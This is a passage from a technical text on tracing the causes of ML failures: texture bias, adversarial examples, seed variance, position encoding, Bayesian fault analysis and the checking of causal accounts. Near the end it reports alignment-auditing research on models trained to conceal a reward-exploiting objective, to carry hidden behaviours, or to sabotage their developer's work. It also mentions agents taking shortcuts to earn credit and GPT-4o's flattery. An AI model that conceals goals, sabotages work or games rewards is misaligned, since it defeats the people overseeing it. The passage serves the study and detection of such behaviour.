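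For a fair comparison, the engineers must match as much else as possible. They should use the same number of training images, the same image alterations during training and the same test set, and give each architecture the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate. If one network is slower, they can't match both the number of training steps and the amount of computation, so they have to choose one or run the experiment both ways. They should also compare the detectors in daylight, since a network that does worse there may simply have trained badly.

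### Texture bias in image classifiers

The best-known attempt to separate these causes concerns convolutional networks, which slide small kernels over an image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network.

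Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose to 81%, which suggests that the earlier preference for texture was not a property of convolution.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied data, architecture and objective. They changed the data by augmentation, altering images at random during training. Standard training crops each photograph at random, often leaving only part of the object. Less severe cropping, combined with colour distortion, blur and noise, had the largest effect on texture bias.

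| Factor | Comparison | Share of shape answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ResNet-50 with standard or altered augmentation | 19.5% → 55.2% |
| Objective | ResNet-50 trained to predict labels or how far an image is rotated | 21.9% → 32.3% |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 or AlexNet, an older and shallower network | 21.9% → 29.8% |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 with convolution or with attention in its place | 23.2% → 20.2% |

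One of Hermann and colleagues' controls shows why comparisons between objectives need matched data augmentation. A network trained with SimCLR, an objective that rewards similar internal values for altered copies of the same image, gave 37.0% shape answers, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. SimCLR comes with its own augmentation, and when Hermann and colleagues used that augmentation with the ordinary objective, the figure was 40.4%, so the augmentation can account for the increase without a change of objective.

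The effect of architecture is harder to interpret because AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ in accuracy as well as structure. AlexNet classified 57.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 75.8%. Replacing convolution with attention is a narrower change, and it made little difference.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later questioned the measurement in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information from images at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut images into small squares and shuffled them. They concluded that it relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy after shuffling.

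Shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared images in which the object categories had become about equally hard to tell apart. All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from distorting shape, which reverses the conclusion again. However, the study also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion, which may explain part of the reversal. At the one setting tabulated, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring even before the images were matched for difficulty.

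The original score also has problems. It is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same paper found that among ResNet-50 networks with different training recipes, those that favoured texture were more accurate, while among different architectures with the same recipe, those that favoured shape were more accurate. An investigator with only one of these groups of networks could reach opposite conclusions depending on which group they had. Removing texture from the background of the test images also raises an ordinary network's score as much as training on stylised images does, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

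We can therefore no longer say that convolutional networks prefer texture in general, because the answer depends on the test. Training can greatly change what a fixed architecture relies on, and this finding has held up. Architecture may also matter, since some networks with modern training remained very sensitive to shuffling, but Burgert and colleagues say that nobody has systematically measured how much it contributes.

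### The origin of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have attributed these errors to the data, the number of dimensions, the training, the objective and the architecture.

The case for data comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature here is any function $f$ of the image, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ an attacker can make:

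$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using such features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether images contain patterns that people can't see but that help a network classify them. They altered each training image imperceptibly until a network mistook it for another class, then gave it that class as its label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary ones. When each class always received the same wrong label, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example, the new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Learning from the visible content would have led it to label ordinary dogs as cats, so it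 must have learned from the alterations.

In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust network. This is strong evidence for a cause in the data, because the training method and the size of the images stayed the same.

It is also evidence that dimension is not a complete explanation, because the rebuilt images had as many dimensions as the originals. Some theorists had argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every image lies close to some error, even if errors are rare.

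The critics mostly disputed how much the data explain. Accuracy was higher, at 88%, when the wrong labels were random, but *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of it. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) described attacks that exploit the quirks of one network. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time, while standard attacks fooled the copy 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the altered images with the wrong labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful for classification.

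Nakkiran also produced the weakness to small changes in input without any fragile features in the data. The network had to tell black squares from white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed almost every answer. A simple classifier could have withstood a change of 0.9. The cause here was overfitting to the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause.

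How much the fragile features help also depends on the objective. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that these features help much less when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They may therefore be shortcuts that work mainly for training with labels.

The architectural explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Each feature lowers the reading of the other two by half its own strength, so if all three are fully active, the readings cancel to zero. An attacker can activate them together, even though natural images may rarely do so. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example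 of ResNet-18, which must distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

Networks trained to resist attacks have less superposition, which seems to support this view. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that such training makes the network abandon fragile features, leaving it fewer to fit in. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the fragile ones. The two explanations are connected because the data and objective influence how many features a network learns, while the architecture sets how many dimensions it has. Superposition then results from an interaction between these factors, so the question of whether data or architecture causes it may have no single answer.

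The paper still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question. Most of the disagreement is about how much each cause contributes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), for example, distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from those that exploit blind spots in one set of parameters.

### When only the seed differs

Two networks with the same data, architecture and objective can pass the same tests and then behave differently in use. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. The training and tests leave part of the behaviour undetermined, and that part depends on the random seed.

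*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports error rates for speech recognition networks trained with six different seeds. On recordings similar to the training data, the rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first set did worst here. If researchers trained one network of each of two architectures and found a 5-point difference on Common Voice, they could not tell whether architecture contributed to it.

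More runs reduce this uncertainty. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Suppose $s$ is 5 points for the braking detector. The standard error is 7.1 points for one run against one, 3.2 for five against five and 1.6 for 20 against 20. A single comparison could not reliably distinguish the heavier penalty's 4-point effect from noise, but the 40-run experiment probably could. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) similarly argues that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

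Choosing the best seed is not a reliable fix. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often researchers could prove that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for images of frost on Mars, scores on the two test sets were weakly correlated.

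Seeds don't always matter this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds of a language model on grammar under 3,264 conditions. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers have to measure the variation between seeds for the behaviour they are investigating, as the uneven results in BehaviorTrace also suggest. If the variation is large, the hazard may exist because nothing in the data or objective rules out the dangerous behaviour, and a new seed would not change that.

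### Position handling in language models

Language models need a way to represent word order, and several failures have been easier to trace to this part of the architecture than to the architecture as a whole. Most models also have a causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later tokens.

According to *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), this mask explains why models do worse on multiple-choice questions when the supporting text comes after the answer options. The gap was 14.7% for ordinary models with a mask and near zero for Dream, a model that can use later tokens within a block. But these were finished models that also differed in their training, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one using the carmaker's forty old detectors.

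*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) varied the mask, the position encoding and the data separately. When the training data favoured particular positions, models with a position encoding could learn a preference for either end of the text, while models with only the mask could learn a preference for the beginning. The architecture therefore limited which of the data's biases a model could learn.

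The most complete experiment concerns ALiBi, a position encoding that makes distant words count for less. Each attention head gives a word at distance $d$ a weight proportional to

$$e^{\,a-md},$$

where $a$ measures how relevant the word is and $m$ is the head's slope. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in a common format this quantity becomes exactly zero once the exponent falls below about −92. If $a$ is 0, a head with a slope of 0.5 is therefore blind to anything more than 184 tokens back. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, confirmed that this happens in three published models. It looked like a good explanation for why ALiBi models struggle to find information in long texts.

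To test it, they trained small language models with every combination of four changes, using five seeds for each of the 16 combinations. All runs used the same data in the same order. One change, clamping, which prevents the distance penalty from pushing weights to zero, made no measurable difference. So although the blindness was real, it did not cause the failure at this scale.

Two other changes mattered together. One replaces distance with its logarithm, so the penalty grows more slowly. The other sets the slopes so that the heads cover a planned range of distances. The table shows how well the models found one fact in texts longer than those in training. A score of 1 is perfect.

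| | Default slopes | Planned slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Logarithmic distance | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Each change alone made retrieval worse, so engineers who tested them one at a time would have rejected both. Combining them improved retrieval, but the right-hand column does not represent exactly the same change in both rows, because Schröder and colleagues recalculated the planned slopes to suit logarithmic distance. Results for the combination also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24, although the improvement is much larger than that variation would explain.

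The experiment ties the failure to how the encoding scales distance, because the data, the objective and the rest of the network stayed fixed. It does not show how large the effect would be with other data or in models much larger than the 148-million-parameter ones tested. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the failure, because average scores on common sense, question answering and language changed by at most one point across all the combinations.

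## Combining causes at several levels into one account

Suppose the carmaker's engineers now have findings from every level. When they replay the night drive with a detection inserted by hand, the controller brakes. Patching shows that one channel responds too weakly to cyclists who appear dark. Retraining shows that more night images, lighter downsampling and a heavier penalty for missed cyclists each reduce the number of misses. To explain the hazard, the engineers have to combine these findings in one causal graph and record how certain they are of each arrow.

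### Joining findings that concern different things

Two findings can share a node only if they concern the same variable. The patching experiment measured one network's response to darkened daylight photographs, while the retraining experiment counted how often new networks missed real cyclists at night. The extra images may have helped through some other mechanism. To find out, the engineers can measure the retrained networks' response to dark cyclists, then weaken it to its old level and see whether the misses return. They should define the variable by what the channel responds to, because channel 12 may do something quite different in a network trained from another seed.

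Features from a sparse autoencoder are riskier nodes because they may not reappear when someone trains another autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

The engineers can then mark each arrow as measured, inferred or assumed. An arrow is *measured* if someone changed the first variable, held the rest fixed and saw the second change. It is *inferred* if other findings make it likely but nobody has made that change, and *assumed* if the account relies on it without a test. The entries below are invented.

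| Arrow | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget → few night images | A change in budget with other plans unchanged | Managers' recollections | Assumed |
| Few night images → weak response | The response in networks retrained with only the images changed | A comparison of old versions | Inferred |
| Weak response → no detection | Patching in both directions | 75% of the gap in scores recovered | Measured, on darkened photographs |
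| No detection → no brake command | A replay with a detection inserted | The controller braked | Measured |
| No brake command → unsafe distance | A track test or simulation | A calculation from speed and distance | Inferred |

A measured association, such as the one among the forty old detectors, does not establish that one factor caused the other, because the budget could have caused both.

An experiment that measures a causal link establishes it only for the conditions tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusal from a layer's activations, they have shown that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the layer has an effect on the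 prompts they tested, though it may not be the only mechanism or work the same way on new attacks. Neither result shows whether a particular change would have stopped the model from complying with a specific request.

Lin and Liu want researchers to list the assumptions behind each causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. Two coders found none in 30 more papers, but they read only titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal such a section. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Applying it to the third arrow in the table would mean stating the assumption that darkened photographs stand in for real nights, then testing it by repeating the patch on a few real night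 frames.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a causal graph without loops in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Software uses these tables to calculate how probable each cause is once a failure has occurred.

HILLS, the three-level version of HAZOP, includes a small fragment of such a network. Its nodes are security threats, their causes and the measures against them, at the lifecycle level and inside the model. One threat leads to a cause at each of these levels, and one countermeasure addresses two causes, so learning how well it works changes the probability of both. The fragment's probabilities are only illustrative. Qi and colleagues explain that experts would have to agree on both the arrows and the probability tables to produce usable ones, and that some of the higher-level concepts are hard to express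 as variables. How to apply the network in practice "remains an open challenge".

The fragment's arrows also run from causes to countermeasures. An engineer can use them to infer what one observation implies about another, but they don't mean that installing the countermeasure weakens the cause. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) has a similar mixture of nodes, covering data suitability, model robustness and test coverage. Better data can improve a detector, but wider test coverage only improves what engineers know about it unless they act on the results.

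Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show what can go wrong when engineers treat a correlation as causal. In their invented example, a camera system misses 5.5% of objects. Their tables imply that it misses only 4.8% of brightly lit objects, yet brightening every image raises the overall miss rate to 5.66%. The lower rate for bright objects is misleading because objects are bright mostly when the sun is out, and good weather helps the camera in other ways. Shifting images towards medium brightness lowers the overall rate to 5.39%. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the causal arrows between variables and to take the probabilities from data, because people's estimates of probabilities are prone to bias.

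### The braking case in numbers

A full probability table for a missed cyclist would need a row for every combination of causes. The noisy-OR model needs only one number per cause, because it assumes that each cause, if present, has its own independent chance of producing the failure, and that the failure occurs if at least one cause produces it. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) adds a "leak", which is always present and represents every cause missing from the graph.

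Suppose the engineers make these guesses and treat the three flaws as independent:

| Cause | Chance that the flaw is present | Chance that it produces the miss if present |
|---|---|---|
| Data: too few cyclists at night | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Architecture: too much downsampling | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Objective: equal penalties | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Anything else | always | 0.05 |

The detector finds the cyclist only if every cause is absent or fails to act. The data flaw is present and acts with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so it does no harm with probability 0.76. The chance of a miss is therefore

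$$1-0.95\times0.76\times0.90\times0.96\approx0.376.$$

If the data flaw is certainly present, 0.76 becomes 0.2 and the chance of a miss rises to 0.836. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{data flaw}\mid\text{miss})=\frac{0.3\times0.836}{0.376}\approx0.67.$$

The same calculation gives 0.35 for architecture and 0.16 for the objective. The three values add up to more than 1 because a detector can have several flaws at once.

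If an audit confirms the data flaw, the probability of the architecture flaw falls from 0.35 to 0.22, although nobody has examined the architecture. The miss had made every possible cause more probable, but once one cause is confirmed, the miss is weaker evidence for the others. Statisticians call this explaining away. The probability stays slightly above the original 0.2 because a detector with both flaws misses more cyclists than a detector with one. If the audit instead rules out the data flaw, the probability of the architecture flaw rises to 0.61.

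Confirming the data flaw therefore doesn't rule out a flaw in the architecture. The chance that the detector also downsamples too heavily is still more than one in five, whether or not it contributed to this miss. If so, a carmaker that stopped investigating after finding the data flaw would leave the architectural flaw in the car.

The probability that a flaw is present also differs from the probability that it produced the miss. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) illustrates this with an elderly smoker who has chest pain. The patient may well have emphysema, but emphysema is probably not causing the pain. The paper proposes two further questions, which have different answers in the braking case.

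| Question, given the miss | Data | Architecture | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw present? | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Would the miss have happened with every other cause removed? | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Would the miss have been avoided if only this flaw had been repaired? | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The last row shows the result of the but-for test. In about 14% of cases, at least two causes acted and no single repair would have prevented the miss.

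Richens and colleagues compared these questions on 1,671 written medical cases. Ranking diseases by probability gave the right diagnosis in 72.5% of cases, about the same as the average of 44 doctors. Using the counterfactual questions with the same disease model raised this to 77.3%. The gain is encouraging for fault-finding in general, but that model covered hundreds of diseases and symptoms, and nobody has a comparable model of how detectors fail.

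### How much the guesses matter

The engineers can change one guess at a time and repeat the calculation.

| Change | Data | Architecture | Objective | Architecture once the data flaw is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Data flaw present with probability 0.1, not 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Data flaw produces the miss with probability 0.5, not 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
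| "Anything else" at 0.3, not 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The ranking is fragile. Given the same evidence, an engineer who thinks data shortages are rarer would investigate the architecture first. The last column barely changes, but its values in all four rows depend on the assumption that the flaws are independent.

The two flaws were not independent in the forty old detectors, because lean budgets caused both. Suppose half the detectors with the data flaw also have the architecture flaw, compared with about 7% of the others, so that 20% have it overall, as before. The miss then raises the probability of the architecture flaw to 0.48, and confirming the data flaw raises it further, to 0.53. The audit result is now evidence for an architecture flaw instead of against one. Leaving out one arrow from the budget had reversed the conclusion, which no adjustment to the numbers in the table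 did.

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. In the invented 40-run experiment with equal penalties, the detector missed 30% of cyclists when engineers had repaired both the data and the downsampling. It missed 72% with only the data flaw and 74% with only the downsampling flaw. The data flaw cut successful detections from 70% to 28%, a strength of 0.6, and the downsampling flaw has a strength of 0.63. Under noisy-OR, a detector with both flaws should miss about 90%, but it missed 80%, so the two flaws overlap more than the model allows.

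Guessed numbers can still help find weak assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, built a small network for an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests. With numbers they admit are "plucked from the air", an incorrect program passed 33% of the time. The main weakness was the test oracle, which decides whether each result is right. The original argument had assumed the oracle was correct. Requiring a specification that is easier to test against cut the figure to 13%.

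The final probability is harder to defend as a reason to release a product. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed for NASA 12 methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument, five of them based on Bayesian networks. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and the review found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the problems in those examples, and that vague words can also mislead, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. For the braking case, the whole table of altered guesses is more informative than any single row.

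### Long chains

The path from few night images to an unsafe distance has four arrows. If the engineers are 80% confident in each, and the arrows are right or wrong independently, their confidence in the whole path is

$$0.8^4\approx0.41.$$

If an account has four causal links, each with a 0.8 probability of being correct, and their errors are independent, the probability that the whole account is correct is about 0.41, so it is more likely wrong than right. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.2, if the errors never coincide, to 0.8, if the same mistake would undermine all four links. For example, a wrongly dated software version could spoil every experiment at once.

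Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same arithmetic to a claim that a company would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. Barrett and colleagues had estimated a 48% chance of detecting a new type of attack in time, an 81% chance of then updating the safety case, and a 56% chance of then taking the system offline. Multiplying these gives about 22%. Multiplication is exact here because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it in general, because a second piece of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, and multiplying lowers it.

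Independent evidence for each arrow greatly increases confidence in the whole chain. If two separate experiments each leave a 20% doubt about an arrow, and their errors are unrelated, the remaining doubt is 4%. Confidence in a chain of four such arrows is then about 85%. The engineers can also test the effect of one end of the chain on the other directly, by changing the night images and measuring how often the car gets too close. That result can hold even if the account of the channel in the middle is wrong.

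### Combinations of causes

Finding causes that act together can take many training runs. Ten development choices with two settings each make $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, all of which are needed to compute Shapley values for ten changes. Training each combination with five seeds would take 5,120 runs. Testing only the original settings, each change alone and each pair of changes takes 56 combinations, or 280 runs, but would miss a failure that occurs only when three particular changes are combined. GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which OpenAI attributes to several changes acting together, may have been such a failure.

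The engineers can use a graph to choose which pairs of flaws to try first. In another invented example from Gansch and colleagues, a system uses two sensors to monitor the road and almost never misses an object unless both sensors miss it. Heavy occlusion, which mainly affects one sensor, makes a miss about 4 times as likely. Dense traffic, which mainly affects the other, makes it about 10 times as likely. Together they make it 32 times as likely, far more than the sum of the two increases. Two conditions that affect the same sensor tend to do less harm, because the other sensor still works. The engineers can therefore start with pairs of flaws that weaken separate safeguards, such as a detector that misses dark cyclists and a radar that filters out slow objects.

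### Feedback loops

Many of these systems contain loops. Braking changes the car's speed, which changes the next image, which affects the next braking command. A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so analysts unroll the loop over time, with separate nodes for each frame.

Slower feedback loops can occur during development. Suppose the carmaker's cars send back only the images in which the detector found a cyclist, and the next detector trains on them. One in five cyclists on the road is riding at night. The first detector finds 90% of cyclists by day and 20% at night, so night-time cyclists make up only about 5% of the cyclists in the images sent back. If the second detector still finds 90% by day but only 10% at night, that share falls below 3% in the next set of images.

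```
night images 1 ──► detector 1 ──► night images 2 ──► detector 2 ──► night images 3
```

Unrolling the loop separates "the shortage of night images" into several causes, one for each version. Correcting the first dataset today would not help the third detector, which learns from data the second one sent back. OpenAI suspects that a similar loop strengthened its models' tendency to mention goblins. Engineers also need separate evidence for each step, unless they assume that every version learns in the same way. That would be a poor assumption if the architecture changed between versions.

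### Where to stop going upstream

The missing images can be traced to a filming plan, the plan to a budget, and the budget to a decision about what to sell. The search has to stop somewhere, and reliability engineers usually stop at a "root cause", which *Bayesian Learning of Causal Relationships for System Reliability* (2020) describes as the initial factor behind a failure and the ideal target for repair. A draft NASA procedure that Leveson quotes defines it more practically as the first act or omission in the chain that policy, practice or an individual could have controlled.

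There is a good case for stopping at the earliest cause that someone can change. Nobody can act on an explanation that ends with "drivers want cheap cars." An early repair can also prevent several failures at once. For example, a protected budget for night filming and computing would improve both the images and the resolution. Each further step upstream adds another causal link, usually with weaker evidence than the last.

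Leveson objects that the choice of a first event is arbitrary. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, because they run out of evidence, or because going further would embarrass someone. The event they stop at then determines what gets fixed. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew landed safely. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and it did not make the design changes that investigators had recommended. Two years later the same sequence of events brought down a DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

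A single causal link between two events can have several explanations. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who wanted the Rozo beacon typed "R", which selected a different beacon, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including the pilot's haste, charts that did not match the navigation computer, and the lack of an international standard. Together, the explanations involve the crew, the airline, the designers of the navigation computer, the company that supplied the charts and navigation data, and the bodies that set international standards.

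Whether a cause can be changed also depends on who is asking. The detector team can change the stride but not the filming budget, so its "earliest changeable cause" will be in the architecture, while the managers' will be in the budget. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had causes in training, in the design of test tasks and in the company's handling of early warnings, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

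Whether a cause can be changed is a sensible test for when to stop searching, but Leveson's cases are strong evidence against using it to choose one cause and drop the rest. After earlier incidents with the Airbus A300, investigators did not list the flight-control software as a cause, so correcting it was recommended but not required. China Airlines postponed the work, and 264 people died when one of its A300s crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The carmaker can avoid this mistake by keeping every changeable cause in the graph, each with a repair and the person responsible for it. It needs to go further upstream only while the next step could add or change a repair.

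## Testing whether a completed trace is right

A reviewer judging another team's causal account can rarely repeat the whole investigation, but checking a few key results takes much less work. These results are, roughly from strongest to weakest, successful predictions of new failures, experiments that remove the cause and then restore it, controls that remove something comparable, repetition across seeds, and a fair search for rival causes.

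### Predicting failures that nobody has used

A team can usually find an explanation that fits the failures it has studied. Predicting failures that were not used to build the explanation is much harder. The reviewer should ask for written predictions before anyone runs the tests, including where the system will not fail. "The detector will miss cyclists on other dark roads" is a weak prediction because most rival explanations imply it too.

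Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they predict the effect of a change. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a language model, proposes a reason and edits the prompt to test it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. A reviewer could ask the team to predict the result for a new pair, such as "ceiling" and "floor". A correct prediction would confirm what triggers the error but would not explain why training left Gemma so sensitive to names.

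*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to AI agents. After an agent fails a task, a language model proposes the condition that triggered the error. The system then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, a new task might require it to query a database and save the result. An explanation passes if the same error recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

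Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had fewer than three new tasks and so were not fully tested. Of the other 94, 20 passed, 26 described an error that recurred too rarely to pass, and 48, about half, described one that never recurred.

Passing is limited evidence for an explanation because every new task contains the suspected trigger. If an agent never saves its reports, an explanation of that failure would pass whichever trigger it named. Matching tasks without the trigger would show that the failure occurs there too. New tests can also be faulty. A reviewing agent rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed the automatic checks, most often because an agent could use a shortcut to earn credit without doing the intended work.

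### Removing the cause and putting it back

If the team has found the cause, removing it should make the hazard rarer and restoring it should bring the hazard back. Teams often skip the restoration, but they need it because a hazard can also become rarer for unrelated reasons, such as an easier test or a bug fix. A repair can also work without reversing the cause, as in OpenAI's insecure-code experiment. A stronger test is to put the suspected cause into a system that never had the hazard. If the hazard then appears, the cause is sufficient in that system.

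If a second flaw is enough to cause the hazard alone, the hazard will persist after the team removes the suspected cause, even if the trace is right. The reviewer should then ask for a run with both removed. The team also needs a control run that removes something comparable to the suspected cause, as in BehaviorTrace.

Repeating the experiment with several seeds guards against luck. Suppose the team retrains the detector with and without the suspected cause on each of five seeds. If the cause has no effect, each pair is equally likely to get better or worse, so the chance of an improvement on all five is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. The chance of an improvement on at least four is

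$$\frac{5+1}{2^5}\approx 19\%,$$

which is too high to rule out luck. With three seeds, even a perfect record has a 12.5% chance of arising by accident.

Finally, the reviewer should ask how hard the team tried to confirm other causes. A team that uses 30 training runs to test whether the data is at fault and one to test the architecture will probably blame the data. A log of every hypothesis and the runs used to test it makes this imbalance easy to see.

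Outside critics can help find rival explanations. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 failed agent runs, each with a causal graph of its errors. One language model drafts the graph, a second reviews it, and two more from different model families challenge it. The benchmark includes only graphs that both of the last two models accept. This should catch careless attributions, but the models' agreement does not test whether the attributed causes are right, because none of the models changes the system and reruns it. Discarding disputed cases may also leave the benchmark with the easier ones.

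### Scoring investigators against a known answer

Researchers can test how often investigators are right by planting a cause and keeping it secret from them. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Sparse autoencoders helped because some of the features active inside the model pointed to the objective. The researchers also introduced a way around the concealment. They made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model may reveal in the user's role what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

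Four teams are too few to rank methods, and no team can repeat the challenge after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search of the training data. Both rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the challenge's model to develop them.

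AuditBench covers more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

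Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind audit in which false accusations did count, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to classify all five models.

| Planted in the model | Investigator | Result |
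|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 succeeded |
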